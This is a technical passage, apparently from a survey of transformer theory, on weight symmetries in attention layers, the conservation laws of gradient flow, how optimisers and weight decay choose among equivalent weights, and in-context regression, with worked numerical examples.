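M₁ occurs three times because the second layer uses the first layer's output in its queries, keys and values. Doubling M₁ therefore multiplies the output by eight, and dividing L by eight offsets this. If we multiply M₁ by λ₁, M₂ by λ₂ and L by ρ, the function stays the same exactly when λ₁³ λ₂ ρ = 1, apart from functions that are always zero. Doubling C₁ and halving W₁ also satisfies this condition, because it doubles M₁, reduces M₂ to a quarter and halves L, and 2³ · ¼ · ½ = 1. In a stack of l layers, λ_i has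 the exponent 3^(l−i).

Theorem 3.7 of Henry and colleagues states that these rescalings are the only freedom in M₁, …, M_l and L, under the following conditions:

- sequences have at least three tokens,
- L is not zero,
- every M_i has rank two or more,
- no M_i after the first is skew-symmetric, meaning equal to minus its own transpose.

Randomly drawn weights satisfy the last three conditions if all widths are at least two.

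For two layers, the idea of the proof is to look at the part of the output at x that is linear in x and otherwise contains only one other token y:

(x M₁ yᵀ) (y M₁ yᵀ)² (y M₂ yᵀ) yL.

Polynomials factor uniquely, and the factors differ in their exponents and in whether they contain x, so in the typical case we can tell which factor belongs to which matrix. This fixes M₁ and L up to scale, but only the symmetric part of M₂, because adding a skew-symmetric matrix to M₂ does not change y M₂ yᵀ. We can determine the rest of M₂ by using inputs with a third token.

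A generic linear stack thus has three freedoms: one scale per layer, an invertible matrix inside each score matrix, and a change of coordinates B between neighbouring layers. A separate lemma for B assumes that all intermediate vectors have width δ, the input and output have width at least δ, and L has rank δ.

### Counting the redundant weights in a stack

If every width, including the inner width of the heads, equals δ, each layer has δ² query weights, δ² key weights and δ² value weights, so a stack of l layers, as Henry and colleagues define it, has 3δ²l weights. Their Corollary 3.8 gives the dimension of the set of functions the stack can compute as (l + 1)δ² − l.

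They state that there are 1.5 times as many weights as dimensions in the limit, but they count (3/2)δ²l weights, half of what their own definition gives. With 3δ²l weights, the ratio is about 3l/(l + 1), which is 1.5 for one layer, 2 for two layers and 2.8 for twelve, and approaches 3 as layers are added.

Narrow heads make the ratio larger. Take twelve layers with δ = 512 and inner width 64, which have 3,932,160 weights:

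| Source of freedom | Redundant dimensions |
|---|---|
| Invertible matrix inside each score matrix | 49,152 |
| Change of coordinates between layers | 2,883,584 |
| One scale per layer | 12 |

About 75% of the weights are redundant, compared with 1.3% for a single such layer. Nearly all of the difference comes from the twelve value matrices. Together they hold over three million numbers, but apart from their effect on the score matrices, they affect the function only through their product L.

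### Stacks of softmax layers

Softmax removes the freedom to rescale but not the other two freedoms. Henry and colleagues therefore conjectured (Conjecture 3.10) that M₁, …, M_l and L are unique for typical weights when softmax, or another positive one-to-one function followed by normalisation, turns the scores into attention weights.

They tested this on two-layer softmax networks with inner width 2. They computed how each output changes with each weight on 250 random three-token inputs, then counted the independent directions of change. The count matched the conjecture for every embedding width from 3 to 10. At width 10, the conjectured dimension is 172, for a network with 280 weights. This test detects only continuous freedom, so it would miss an isolated second solution, such as the one from swapping a key and a value direction.

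In *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, Konda (2026) has since proved the conjecture for softmax and for all other functions it covers that equal a convergent power series near zero. For softmax, L must be nonzero and no M_i before the last may be skew-symmetric. Inputs of two tokens are enough. The conjecture remains open for functions without such a power series.

The proof uses nearly equal tokens. If two tokens are m + εz and m − εz, a softmax layer with identity values and score matrix M moves their average by about ε²(m M zᵀ)z. It also shrinks their offsets from the average from ±εz to about ±ε³(z M zᵀ)z. The next layer therefore receives tokens that are much closer together, so its effect on the average is of order ε⁶, and the third layer's is of order ε¹⁸. Because these effects have different orders in ε, one can recover the score matrices one after another.

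The same shrinking makes deep layers hard to measure. In one dimension with M = 1, the tokens 1.1 and 0.9 are about 0.002 apart after the first layer and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ apart after a second such layer. Konda calculated the effect for a three-layer network whose 96-dimensional weight space has 44 redundant dimensions and 52 that affect the output. When the query and key weights are small, a numerical test that treats singular values below 10⁻¹⁰ of the largest as zero finds only 40 of the 52. The missing twelve belong to the last layer's score matrix. A count like the one by Henry and colleagues can therefore overstate the redundancy, although theirs matched the prediction.

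### Residual connections and normalisation layers

None of these theorems about stacked layers covers residual connections, which almost all transformers use to add each layer's input to its output. Residual connections remove most of the freedom to change coordinates. If B multiplies the vectors after a layer, it must also multiply the vectors before it, because the connection adds those vectors to the layer's output. The same B must therefore apply throughout the network. Trainable embedding and output matrices can absorb B, but if they are fixed, B must be the identity.

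A linear attention layer with a residual connection still has a scaling symmetry, since X + (X C Xᵀ) X W does not change when we double C and halve W. Henry and colleagues believe that residual connections break this symmetry and make the M_i and L generically unique, which cannot be right as stated. Residual connections do break the symmetry of rescaling across layers, such as doubling C₁ and dividing W₂ by eight.

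Normalisation layers restrict B further. Root-mean-square normalisation, the usual kind in current language models, divides each token's vector by the root mean square of its entries. Once the learned gains that follow are absorbed into the next weight matrices, this operation commutes with a rotation or reflection, but not with a general B, which changes the lengths of different vectors by different factors. Multiplying the token vectors at every layer by the same positive number also leaves the output unchanged if a final normalisation precedes the output matrix. Layer normalisation, an older method, also subtracts the mean of the entries, so B must preserve the direction (1, …, 1) too, unless the preceding weights already do the subtraction.

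These changes follow from the algebra, but for networks with residual connections that does not prove that no others exist. Konda leaves such networks, and those with several heads, to future work. For twelve single-head layers with d = 512 and inner width 64, the known freedoms are:

| Network | Known redundant dimensions | Proved complete for typical weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, no residual connections | 2,932,748 | yes, by Henry and colleagues |
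| Softmax, no residual connections | 2,932,736 | yes, by Konda |
| Softmax, residual connections, fixed embedding and output matrices | 49,152 | no |
| Softmax, residual connections, root-mean-square normalisation, trainable embedding and output matrices | 179,969 | no |

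## Which of the equivalent weights training reaches

In the toy model y = a·b·x, gradient descent with very small steps moved the weights (a, b) from (1, 4) to about (1.45, 4.14). The difference b² − a² was 15 at both points. This difference is a conserved quantity, meaning a combination of weights that stays constant under gradient flow. Gradient flow is the idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Together with ab = 6, the conserved quantity determines the end point up to sign. A linear attention layer on one-hot tokens has a similar quantity for every vocabulary item, so we can calculate which of the equivalent weights training reaches.

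### One conserved quantity per token

Take a layer with one output. Let w(ν) be the value of token ν, and let c_ν be column ν of C, which holds the scores that all tokens give to ν. The loss depends on the weights only through the pair effects T(μ, ν) = C(μ, ν)·w(ν). If g(μ, ν) is the derivative of the loss with respect to T(μ, ν), gradient flow changes the weights at the rates

dC(μ, ν)/dt = −g(μ, ν)·w(ν),
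dw(ν)/dt = −Σ_μ g(μ, ν)·C(μ, ν).

From these rates we can calculate how fast the squares grow. The squared norm ‖c_ν‖² changes at the rate −2w(ν)·Σ_μ g(μ, ν)·C(μ, ν), and w(ν)² changes at exactly the same rate. Their difference

w(ν)² − ‖c_ν‖²

therefore stays constant, whatever the data.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu prove this in a lemma for their convergence theorem. The theorem assumes that training starts with C = 0 and every value equal to some b > 0. The difference is then b² throughout training, so w(ν)² never falls below b². The proof needs this lower bound because the gradient for column ν of C contains the factor w(ν). If the column and the value were both zero, neither would change, and the layer could not learn the token's effects. With every value at least b, the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−2mb²t), where m is the smallest nonzero curvature of the loss as a function of the pair-effect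 table.

### The end point from a start at C = 0

Suppose that the data determine the table, and let p be the norm of its column for token ν. At a perfect fit, ‖c_ν‖ = p/|w(ν)|. Substituting this into the conserved quantity gives w² − p²/w² = b², and therefore

w² = (b² + √(b⁴ + 4p²)) / 2.

The value cannot cross zero on the way, so it keeps the sign of b. The end point is fully determined.

For example, in a simplified version of the collision task, each agent lowers the output by one at its own position and at the two nearest positions on each side. The designed weights have five ones in the token's score column and a value of −1, so p² = 5. With b = 1, the formula gives w² = (1 + √21)/2 ≈ 2.79. Training ends with a value of about 1.67 and five scores of about −0.60. The value and the scores all have the opposite sign to the designed ones, but each product is still −1, so the function is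 the same.

The starting value decides how the two factors share the work:

| Starting value b | Final value | Final scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.50 | −0.67 |
| 1 | 1.67 | −0.60 |
| 3 | 3.09 | −0.32 |
| 10 | 10.00 | −0.10 |
| −1 | −1.67 | 0.60 |

No starting value would have led to the designed weights, because their conserved quantity is 1 − 5 = −4, while a start at C = 0 always has a positive one. This is true even with perfect data and unlimited training time.

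If the scores start nonzero, the conserved quantity can be negative. The same formula then gives the size of the final value, with this quantity in place of b², but the value can change sign during training. Suppose all entries of C and w for 360 one-hot tokens start as independent normal random variables with variance 1/360. Each column then has a squared norm of about 1 and each squared value is about 0.003, so every token's conserved quantity is close to −1. In the example, values end near 1.34 with scores near −0.75, or near −1.34 with scores near 0.75. The two outcomes are equally likely for any one token, because flipping the signs of its starting value and scores flips their signs throughout training.

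With several outputs, w(ν)² becomes the squared norm of row ν of W, and p becomes the norm of the token's effects on all outputs. The formula still gives the row's norm, but initialization no longer fixes its sign.

When the data do not determine the pair-effect table, the initial weights also influence which function the layer learns. In an earlier example with three tokens, the training set was the three pairs of different tokens. If all values start at the same very large b, they barely change during training, and each row of C ends at the smallest solution that fits the data. Token 3's true row in the table is (4, 0, −2), but training reaches (2, −2, 0), which also gives the correct outputs on the training pairs. On the sequence 1, 2, 3, the learned layer outputs 0 at token 3, but the correct output is 2.

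### When the learned matrix is a multiple of the true one

Once the layer fits, column ν of the learned C is the true column multiplied by w*(ν)/w(ν), where w* is the true value and w is the learned one. The learned C is a scalar multiple of the true C if this ratio is the same for every token that has an effect.

The ratio is the same if all true values, all starts and all column norms are equal. On a looped grid where effects depend only on relative position, every column has the same norm. Training from C = 0 and b = 1 then gives −0.60 times the designed matrix in the example, and the pattern would still be recognisable in a plot.

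Unequal column norms change the shading. For example, if the grid had edges, an agent at the edge would affect three positions instead of five, and its scores would end near −0.66 instead of −0.60. A very large b nearly removes this difference because all values stay close to b. The learned C is then approximately the pair-effect table divided by b, even if the true values differ between tokens.

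Unequal starting values can have a much stronger effect. If half the tokens start at b = 1 and half at b = −1, half the columns in the one-hot example end with scores of −0.60 and the rest with 0.60.

For arbitrary real tokens, a single head can normally vary only in the scale λ without changing the function, so a learned C that computes the right function is a multiple of the true C. Gradient flow then conserves only one number, ‖C‖² − ‖W‖², where the norms include all entries. In the two-dimensional running example, the true weights have ‖C‖² = 6 and ‖W‖² = 3. Training that starts with C = 0 and ‖W‖² = 1 keeps the difference at −1, so if it reaches the same function, the learned C must be 0.79 or −0.79 times the true C.

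### What happened in the collision experiment

Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained their layer with one-hot embeddings of the 360 positions and, separately, with embeddings made of sines and cosines. In both versions the test error was near 10⁻⁷, but the learned matrices looked different from the designed ones.

They then multiplied each token's scores by its value, for both the learned and the designed weights, and compared the products. This removed the visible mismatch. The remaining mean squared difference is about 10⁻⁴ according to the main text and about 10⁻⁵ according to the figure captions. These figures correspond to typical differences of about 0.01 and 0.003, for table entries of 0 and −1.

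These differences are small, but larger than expected from the test error. Each output is the sum of 20 table entries, one for each agent. If those entries had independent errors with mean square 10⁻⁴, the output's mean squared error would be about 2 × 10⁻³, or 20,000 times the reported test error. The weight comparison and the test error may use different scales. The agreement is still good evidence that per-token scaling explains the mismatch, since the raw matrices did not overlap at all.

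The conserved quantity suggests how the sinusoidal version lost its diagonal pattern. Sinusoidal vectors for different positions are orthogonal, but each has a squared norm of 180 instead of 1. For orthogonal embeddings with squared norm s, let v(ν) be the value of token ν and S_ν the column of scores that all tokens give it. Gradient flow then conserves

s·v(ν)² − ‖S_ν‖².

With s = 180, p² = 5 and scores that start at zero, a value that starts at 1 ends at about 1.013, so nearly all of the learning happens in the scores. The final values therefore depend strongly on the starting ones.

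If all token values start equal, the learned C stays diagonal. Setting all entries of W to the same number does not make the token values equal, because the sum of the sines and cosines varies with position. If the entries are drawn independently from a normal distribution, half the tokens have negative values on average.

Suppose that the final values all have the same size but random signs, with half of them negative. The weight in each row of the learned C is then spread over all 360 entries. We estimate that the diagonal entry typically falls to about 6% of the size it would have with equal values, while the other entries in its row are about 5% of that size. The diagonal is therefore no longer visible, although the learned weights compute exactly the right function.

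This explanation is possible but not established. Ustaomeroglu and Qu do not state which optimiser or starting values they used. Plain gradient descent from equal token values would have preserved the diagonal, so the mismatch suggests that they used a different optimiser, unequal starting token values, or both.

### Separate query and key matrices

Most layers store C as W_Q W_Kᵀ, which adds more redundant directions and more conserved quantities. Under gradient flow,

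W_Qᵀ W_Q − W_Kᵀ W_K

stays constant, because both terms change at the same rate. If W is also the product of a value matrix W_V and an output matrix W_O, the same argument shows that W_Vᵀ W_V − W_O W_Oᵀ is constant. *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (2026) uses the second law for a start at which this difference is zero. The two matrices then stay balanced throughout training.

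*Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) proves that, for a single softmax attention layer, these are the only independent conservation laws near any weights for which the stacked query and key matrices, and the stacked value and output matrices, have full rank. It also gives laws for several heads but leaves open whether that list is complete. *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (2026) also covers multi-head softmax attention, with and without position encoding.

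The conserved differences are symmetric a × a matrices, so a head with inner width a = 64 has 2,080 independent conserved numbers for its queries and keys. The invertible matrix G that can sit between W_Q and W_K has 4,096 entries. The remaining 2,016 directions are rotations, which turn queries and keys together and leave their lengths unchanged. No conserved number measures these rotations, but the starting weights still determine which one gradient descent reaches. If we rotate the starting weights, the whole training path rotates with them, and C at each step is the same as it would be without the rotation.

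Full rotary position encoding reduces G to one rotation and one stretching factor for each pair of coordinates. Only the stretching factors produce conserved numbers, so a head of width 64 has 32 of them.

### Adam depends on the coordinates

Adam, an optimiser used to train many large language models, adjusts each weight's step according to the size of that weight's recent gradients, so early in training, weights with large and small gradients move by similar amounts. An idealised version moves every weight with a nonzero gradient at the same speed.

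In the collision example, the five scores then fall from 0 at the same rate as the value rises from 1, so the value minus the magnitude of each score stays at 1. The layer fits when the product of the value and a score has magnitude 1. This happens at a value of 1.618 and scores of −0.618, close to the 1.67 and −0.60 that gradient flow reaches. But with this optimiser, the number of ones in the column doesn't affect the result. A position at the edge with three ones reaches the same value and scores, so C would be a scalar multiple of the truth, whereas gradient flow changes the relative sizes of its entries.

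Changing the basis can also change Adam's result. If the sinusoidal vectors had length one, gradient descent from matching initial weights would produce the same scores and values as with one-hot vectors at every step. Adam would not, because it rescales each entry of C and W separately, and with sinusoidal vectors each entry affects many tokens.

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, tested this in transformers. He started pairs of models that computed the same function and differed only by a rotation shared between the queries and keys of each head. Under gradient descent, the two models stayed indistinguishable apart from numerical error. Under Adam, they separated at the first step, by about 10,000 times as much as a pair that differed only by a tiny random perturbation. At the end of training, their matrices C differed by 56%. In softmax attention, a head's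 function normally determines C, so the arbitrary choice of coordinates had changed what the heads computed, not just which of the equivalent weights training reached.

A version of Adam that uses one shared step-size adjustment for all weights avoids this problem. In the limit of small steps, it follows the same path as gradient flow at a different speed, so the conservation laws still hold.

Singh also compared how well nine optimisers recovered a 40 × 40 matrix of rank three from measurements that infinitely many matrices fit. Gradient descent, the shared-step version of Adam, and two other optimisers that respect rotations each reached a relative error below 0.3 at some learning rate. None of the five that adjust coordinates separately did, and Adam's error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 at all five learning rates where it fitted the data. Respecting rotations was not sufficient, since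 one method that respects them had an error of 0.61. It was not necessary either, since a method based on the signs of gradients recovered the matrix almost perfectly after its step size was reduced over a long period.

Adam may not reach the same solution as gradient descent, even with smaller steps. Singh compared the matrices fitted by the two methods on four hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths at each point. As the steps got smaller, the distance between the matrices stopped shrinking at hundreds to thousands of times the distance between two gradient-descent runs with different step sizes.

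### Finite steps and gradient noise

Real gradient descent takes steps of some size η, and the conserved quantity then drifts. For a one-hot token with gradient column g, one step changes w² − ‖c‖² by exactly

η²·[(g·c)² − w²‖g‖²].

If the loss in the collision example is half the squared error in the token's column, the gradient always points along c, and each step multiplies the conserved quantity by 1 − η²‖g‖². With η = 0.1, this quantity falls from 1 to about 0.83 over training, and the value ends at 1.64 instead of 1.67. With η = 0.01, it falls only to about 0.98. Finite steps in this example move the weights towards balance, where |w| = ‖c‖, until the error reaches zero.

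*On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) starts from an earlier theorem that, at a constant step size, the error in a conservation law grows linearly with the number of steps. It tracks this error in a small character-level language model with six layers of six heads, two of which use grouped-query attention. Training uses stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a few examples. It omits dropout and gradient clipping because either might interfere with the laws. As a control, the paper also tracks sums of the query and key terms, which gradient flow does not conserve.

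Noise in the gradient can keep the weights moving after the model fits the data. If all labels are exact, as in the collision task, every example has zero gradient at a perfect fit, so training on random batches stops there too. With noisy labels, each batch has a nonzero gradient even when the average gradient is zero.

Suppose that this noise is independent and has the same variance σ² in all n entries of g. The formula for one step then gives an average change in w² − ‖c‖² of

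η²σ²·(‖c‖² − n·w²).

The drift stops only when ‖c‖² = n·w². In the collision example, where n = 360, the value shrinks in size from 1.67 to about 0.34, while the scores grow from 0.60 to about 2.9. Noise makes the values shrink because each value multiplies the noise in 360 scores. The drift per step is proportional to η², so with small steps a training run may end long before the weights reach this point.

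The weights of a softmax head can keep changing even without noise. In the benchmark task of *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), a model must find the matching item in its context and copy from it. A minimal softmax model of this task may have many solutions at finite weights or none. If it has none, the loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit. In a range of settings, gradient descent made the weights grow in the direction that gives the correct item the largest margin over the others. Under explicit assumptions, the paper proves that the norm of the score matrix grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so the size of the learned scores depends on how long the model was trained. For example, doubling the norm reached after a thousand steps takes about a million steps in total.

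### What weight decay prefers

Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at each step. With plain gradient descent, this is the same as adding γ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Equivalent weights have the same training loss but different sums of squares, so weight decay selects among them.

For a one-hot token, the sum w² + p²/w² is smallest when w² = p, which gives the score column and the value the same norm. In the collision example, the value ends near 1.50 or −1.50 and the scores near −0.67 or 0.67. Weight decay penalizes both signs equally. If all 360 tokens have an effect, 2³⁶⁰ sign combinations remain, and a sinusoidal C can still lose its diagonal.

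This selection can be slow, and the data may have determined the function long before it finishes. Weight decay multiplies the conserved difference by about 1 − 2ηγ at each step. With η = 0.1 and γ = 10⁻⁴, the difference takes about 230,000 steps to shrink to 1% of its starting value.

Weight decay also changes the function a little. If the loss is half the squared error in each column of the pair-effect table, weight decay reduces each column's norm by γ, or to zero if the norm is below γ. A token with a very weak effect can therefore have a learned effect of exactly zero.

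Weight decay also removes parts of C that don't affect the scores on the training data. In the earlier example with 100 linearly independent tokens in 128 dimensions, 6,384 directions of C have no effect on the scores. Gradient descent leaves the starting values in these directions unchanged, so a plot of the learned C can partly show its random initialisation. Weight decay gradually shrinks these values to zero. Adam can also change C in these directions, because it rescales each entry of the gradient separately, which may turn the gradient away from the directions that the tokens span.

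When W_Q and W_K are separate, weight decay acts on their entries instead of on those of C. Among all factorisations of a given C, the smallest value of half the sum of their squared entries is the nuclear norm of C, the sum of its singular values. For the running example with rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), the singular values are 2.29 and 0.87, so this minimum is 3.16. The earlier factorisation with the identity as W_Q gives 4.

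A nuclear-norm penalty favours matrices of low rank. If the loss is half the squared distance from this C and γ = 1, the penalty lowers each singular value by 1, but not below 0. The singular values become 1.29 and 0, so the rank falls to one. The same decay applied directly to the entries of C would halve both singular values and keep the rank at two.

For a single linear head on arbitrary real tokens, weight decay cannot lower the rank of C without changing the function, because rescaling a matrix does not change its rank. Per-token scaling on a one-hot vocabulary also preserves rank. A lower rank in a trained head therefore means either that weight decay changed the function or that the data left part of C undetermined.

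Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, found that weight decay substantially reduced the rank of both the query–key and the value–output products in vision and language models. They also found that low-rank products could harm language modelling, and saw benefits from setting the weight decay of attention layers separately from that of other layers.

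*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that stronger weight decay also lowered the rank of these products in OLMo-2-1B language models, but the default setting left them close to full rank. The mathematical preference for low rank is therefore a poor guide to a particular model without knowing how strong its weight decay was. The paper suggests that the lower rank may help explain why models trained with more decay adapt better to later training.

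Training W_Q and W_K separately can favour a product with low nuclear norm, even without weight decay. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) cites a result that gradient flow does this in one-layer softmax attention. Its own analysis is Bayesian. It places a normal prior on the entries of both matrices, which plays the role of weight decay, and derives the resulting penalty on their product. The penalty is proportional to size for large singular values and to the square of size for small ones. In this analysis, replacing the two matrices with a single C is harmless when the inner width is much larger than the embedding dimension, but not when the two sizes are similar. Heads in language models usually have an inner width well below the embedding dimension, so a theory that trains C directly can predict the wrong rank for them.

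## Learned weights compared with gradient descent in in-context regression

In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. For one such task, predicting the values of a random linear function, a known set of attention weights carries out a step of gradient descent on the examples. Trained layers have nearly the same weights once the free scale λ is removed. Some researchers have concluded that these layers learn by gradient descent while they process their input.

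### The task and the hand-built weights

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) tested transformers on this task with 20-dimensional inputs. Each prompt has its own hidden vector θ, drawn from a standard normal distribution. The prompt contains n example inputs xᵢ with their answers yᵢ = θ·xᵢ, followed by a query input x_q, and the model has to predict θ·x_q. The baselines included least squares and a cruder method that estimates θ by averaging the vectors yᵢxᵢ.

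In studies of linear attention, each example usually forms one token (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the last token is (x_q, 0). The prediction is the last entry of the output at that token.

A learner could also fit a vector v to the examples by gradient descent on the loss (1/2n) Σᵢ (v·xᵢ − yᵢ)². At v = 0 the gradient is −(1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, so one step of size η gives the prediction

(η/n) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x_q).

A linear attention layer computes exactly this if

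- C is the identity in its first d rows and columns and zero elsewhere,
- W has η/n in its bottom right corner and zeros elsewhere.

The query's score for example i is then x_q·xᵢ, and that example's value is (η/n)yᵢ. Setting η = 1 gives the cruder method above.

For example, let θ = (2, 3) and η = 0.4, and let the examples be (1, 0) with answer 2 and (1, 2) with answer 8. For the query (0, 1), the scores are 0 and 2 and the values are 0.4 and 1.6, so the layer predicts 3.2, while the correct answer is 3. If θ were (2, −3), the layer would predict −1.6, while the correct answer would be −3. Least squares would give the exact answer in both cases.

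Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) published these weights in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, except for a sign that matters only when there are several layers. They also trained a layer with Adam on fresh random functions, usually with ten examples and ten-dimensional inputs. For the comparison, they tuned η on 10,000 tasks. The trained layer and the layer with the published weights made almost identical predictions, and changing the range of the inputs or the size of θ raised both losses equally.

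To compare the weights, they divided the learned C by the mean of its diagonal and multiplied W by the same number. The learned and hand-built matrices then looked the same, and weights halfway between them had the same loss. Without this rescaling, the halfway weights can have a different loss even when the two original sets are equivalent. For example, (C, W) and (4C, W/4) are equivalent, but their midpoint is (2.5C, 0.625W), whose predictions are 56% too large.

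### The global minimum

*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) points out that the prediction depends on only about half of the weights. The last row of C has no effect because the query token ends in zero, and only the last column of W matters. For ten-dimensional inputs, each matrix has 121 entries, but only 110 in C and 11 in W affect the prediction. Gradient descent on C and W leaves the other entries at their starting values.

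Ahn and colleagues also found the global minimum for normally distributed inputs with covariance matrix S. Up to the scale λ, W has 1/n in its corner, and the first d rows and columns of C are Γ⁻¹, where

Γ = (1 + 1/n)·S + (tr S/n)·I

and tr S is the sum of the input variances. All other entries that affect the prediction are zero.

We can derive Γ from the covariance Ŝ = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢᵀxᵢ of the inputs in one prompt. If M is the input block of C, the layer predicts x_q M Ŝ θᵀ. The loss is lowest when M times the average of Ŝ² equals the average of Ŝ. The average of Ŝ² is SΓ and the average of Ŝ is S, so M = Γ⁻¹.

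If all inputs have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, the learned weights implement a plain gradient step with η = n/(n + d + 1). Otherwise they implement preconditioned gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by a matrix before taking the step. For two inputs with variances 1 and ¼ and n = 20, the diagonal entries of Γ⁻¹ are 0.90 and 3.08, compared with 1 and 4 for the inverse covariance.

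With at least two input dimensions, λ is the only remaining freedom in the entries that affect the output. If there is only one input dimension, a layer can also swap its key and value directions, making the score x_q·yᵢ and the value xᵢ/n. Ahn and colleagues miss this swap when they state in their proof that the minimum for each input coordinate is unique, but the mistake affects their conclusion only when d = 1.

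Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, allowed noisy answers and proved that every global minimum makes the predictions of one gradient step. They rewrote the loss as a constant plus the distance between the layer's estimate of θ and that of ridge regression, the best possible method for this task. Ridge regression must invert a matrix that depends on the examples, which a single linear layer can't do, so one gradient step is the best approximation this architecture allows. For ten examples and ten-dimensional inputs like those of von Oswald and colleagues, we calculate that the best plain step leaves about half the variance of the answers unexplained, although ten noise-free examples determine θ completely.

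These theorems assume unlimited training prompts. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* reports that random fluctuations in a finite training set act as implicit regularisation, so the learned matrix may differ from Γ⁻¹.

### Which starting weights lead there

A formula for the global minimum does not alone show that training finds it. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) proved in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* that gradient flow reaches the global minimum from a specific initialization. The corner of W starts at a small σ > 0, the input block of C starts at σ times a positive semidefinite matrix of norm one, and all other entries start at zero. They left other random initializations to future work.

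This initialization gives C and W equal norms, and gradient flow keeps them equal, so the initialization also determines λ. For ten examples and ten uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, the diagonal entries of C end at 0.39 and the corner entry of W ends at 1.23, excluding the layer's built-in factor of 1/n. The corresponding hand-built weights are 1 and 0.48, which have the same product.

*Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to several heads and compares two ways of storing C. In the merged form, each head has a single matrix C_h. In the separate form, which is closer to practice, each head has a query matrix and a key matrix. The paper initializes at zero the entries that the solution does not need, and they stay at zero.

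In the merged form, training can come to rest only where all weights are zero, which is unstable, or where

Σ_h w_h C_h = Γ⁻¹.

Here w_h is the corner of head h's value matrix, C_h is now the input block alone, and the layer again divides by n. With eight heads and four-dimensional inputs, this condition imposes 16 equations on 136 weights, so the global minima form a 120-dimensional set. When training starts from small weights, the loss stays on a plateau and then drops once. The plateau lasts longer when the starting weights are smaller.

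For any two heads g and h, gradient flow conserves w_g·w_h minus the sum of the products of matching entries in C_g and C_h. If the initial weights are very small, these differences stay close to zero, so every C_h is nearly w_h times one shared matrix. All heads therefore end with multiples of Γ⁻¹ that differ in size and sign, and each contributes a share of the same gradient step.

In the separate form, by contrast, training can come to rest at 2^d different functions if each head's queries and keys are one-dimensional. Each function corresponds to a subset of the eigenvectors of S, which are the principal directions of the inputs. The layer predicts correctly along the directions in that subset and ignores the others.

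When training starts from small weights, it passes near several of these functions in turn. With four heads and input variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the loss dropped four times, and at each drop the key of one head aligned with a new eigenvector of the input covariance. If training stops after m drops, the layer approximately performs principal component regression, using only the m directions with the largest variance. Some plateaus between drops are shorter when the query and key vectors are longer. Zhang, Singh and colleagues also observed one drop in softmax attention with merged key and query weights, and several when those weights were separate.

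Both forms compute the same function, but in one every head computes the whole function at a smaller scale, and in the other each head handles a single direction. The function does not require this particular division into directions. If Γ⁻¹ were the 2 × 2 identity, two heads could read the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), or (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Single-direction heads usually cannot be mixed like this, but these can because they all pass on the same value, yᵢ, up to scale.

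The course of training also depends on the optimiser and the starting weights. The Muon optimiser gives all directions of a gradient matrix about the same step size. In an idealised version of it, all heads learn at the same time, according to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026). *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) starts the query and key matrices at small multiples of the identity. This puts the layer in the eigenvector basis from the beginning, so training only rescales fixed principal directions. Results for merged query and key matrices may therefore describe the end of training accurately but not how the weights get there. Theorists still often merge these matrices, for example in *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026).

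### Several layers

To take several gradient steps, von Oswald and colleagues stack layers with residual connections and make the corner of W negative. Each layer then subtracts its predictions from the examples' answers, and the next layer works on the remaining errors. The query's last entry accumulates the negative of the prediction, so the model flips the sign at the end.

Trained two-layer models with the same weights in both layers outperformed two steps of gradient descent. They matched a variant called GD++, which also multiplies the inputs by I − γXXᵀ (with inputs as the columns of X) to even out their variances. Five layers with separate weights made nearly the same predictions as five steps of GD++ with a separate η and γ for each step. But the midpoint test worked for only some training runs. Von Oswald and colleagues suspect that scales in different layers affect each other.

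Equivalent weights can also fail the midpoint test when they apply the same step sizes in a different order. Two layers that take gradient steps of sizes 0.5 and 1, in either order, leave the fraction (1 − 0.5s)(1 − s) of the error along a direction with variance s. Halfway between these two settings, both steps have size 0.75 and leave a different fraction, (1 − 0.75s)². A failed midpoint test therefore does not prove that two models use different algorithms.

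Ahn and colleagues have theorems for several layers, but only for restricted weights. In all of them, the scores ignore the answers yᵢ.

| Layers | Further restrictions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Values contain only yᵢ, score matrices symmetric, uncorrelated inputs of variance 1 | Some global minimum takes two steps with a separate step size for each coordinate |
| Any number | Values contain only yᵢ | Near-zero gradients occur among weights whose score matrices are multiples of S⁻¹ |
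| Any number | Values may also change the inputs, but not mix them with yᵢ | The same holds for a family that runs a preconditioned form of GD++ |

The last two results do not show that these points are minima. In experiments that trained three-layer models on five-dimensional inputs with Adam, the weights approached these families and the loss came close to zero. The models had the same restrictions, so the experiments could not find solutions of another form.

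*Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* gives a stronger result for linear layers that share their weights. At the global minimum, the model performs several steps of preconditioned gradient descent, and gradient flow converges to this minimum quickly. Step sizes also can't be exchanged between layers, because all steps use the same weights.

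### Hidden vectors with a non-zero mean

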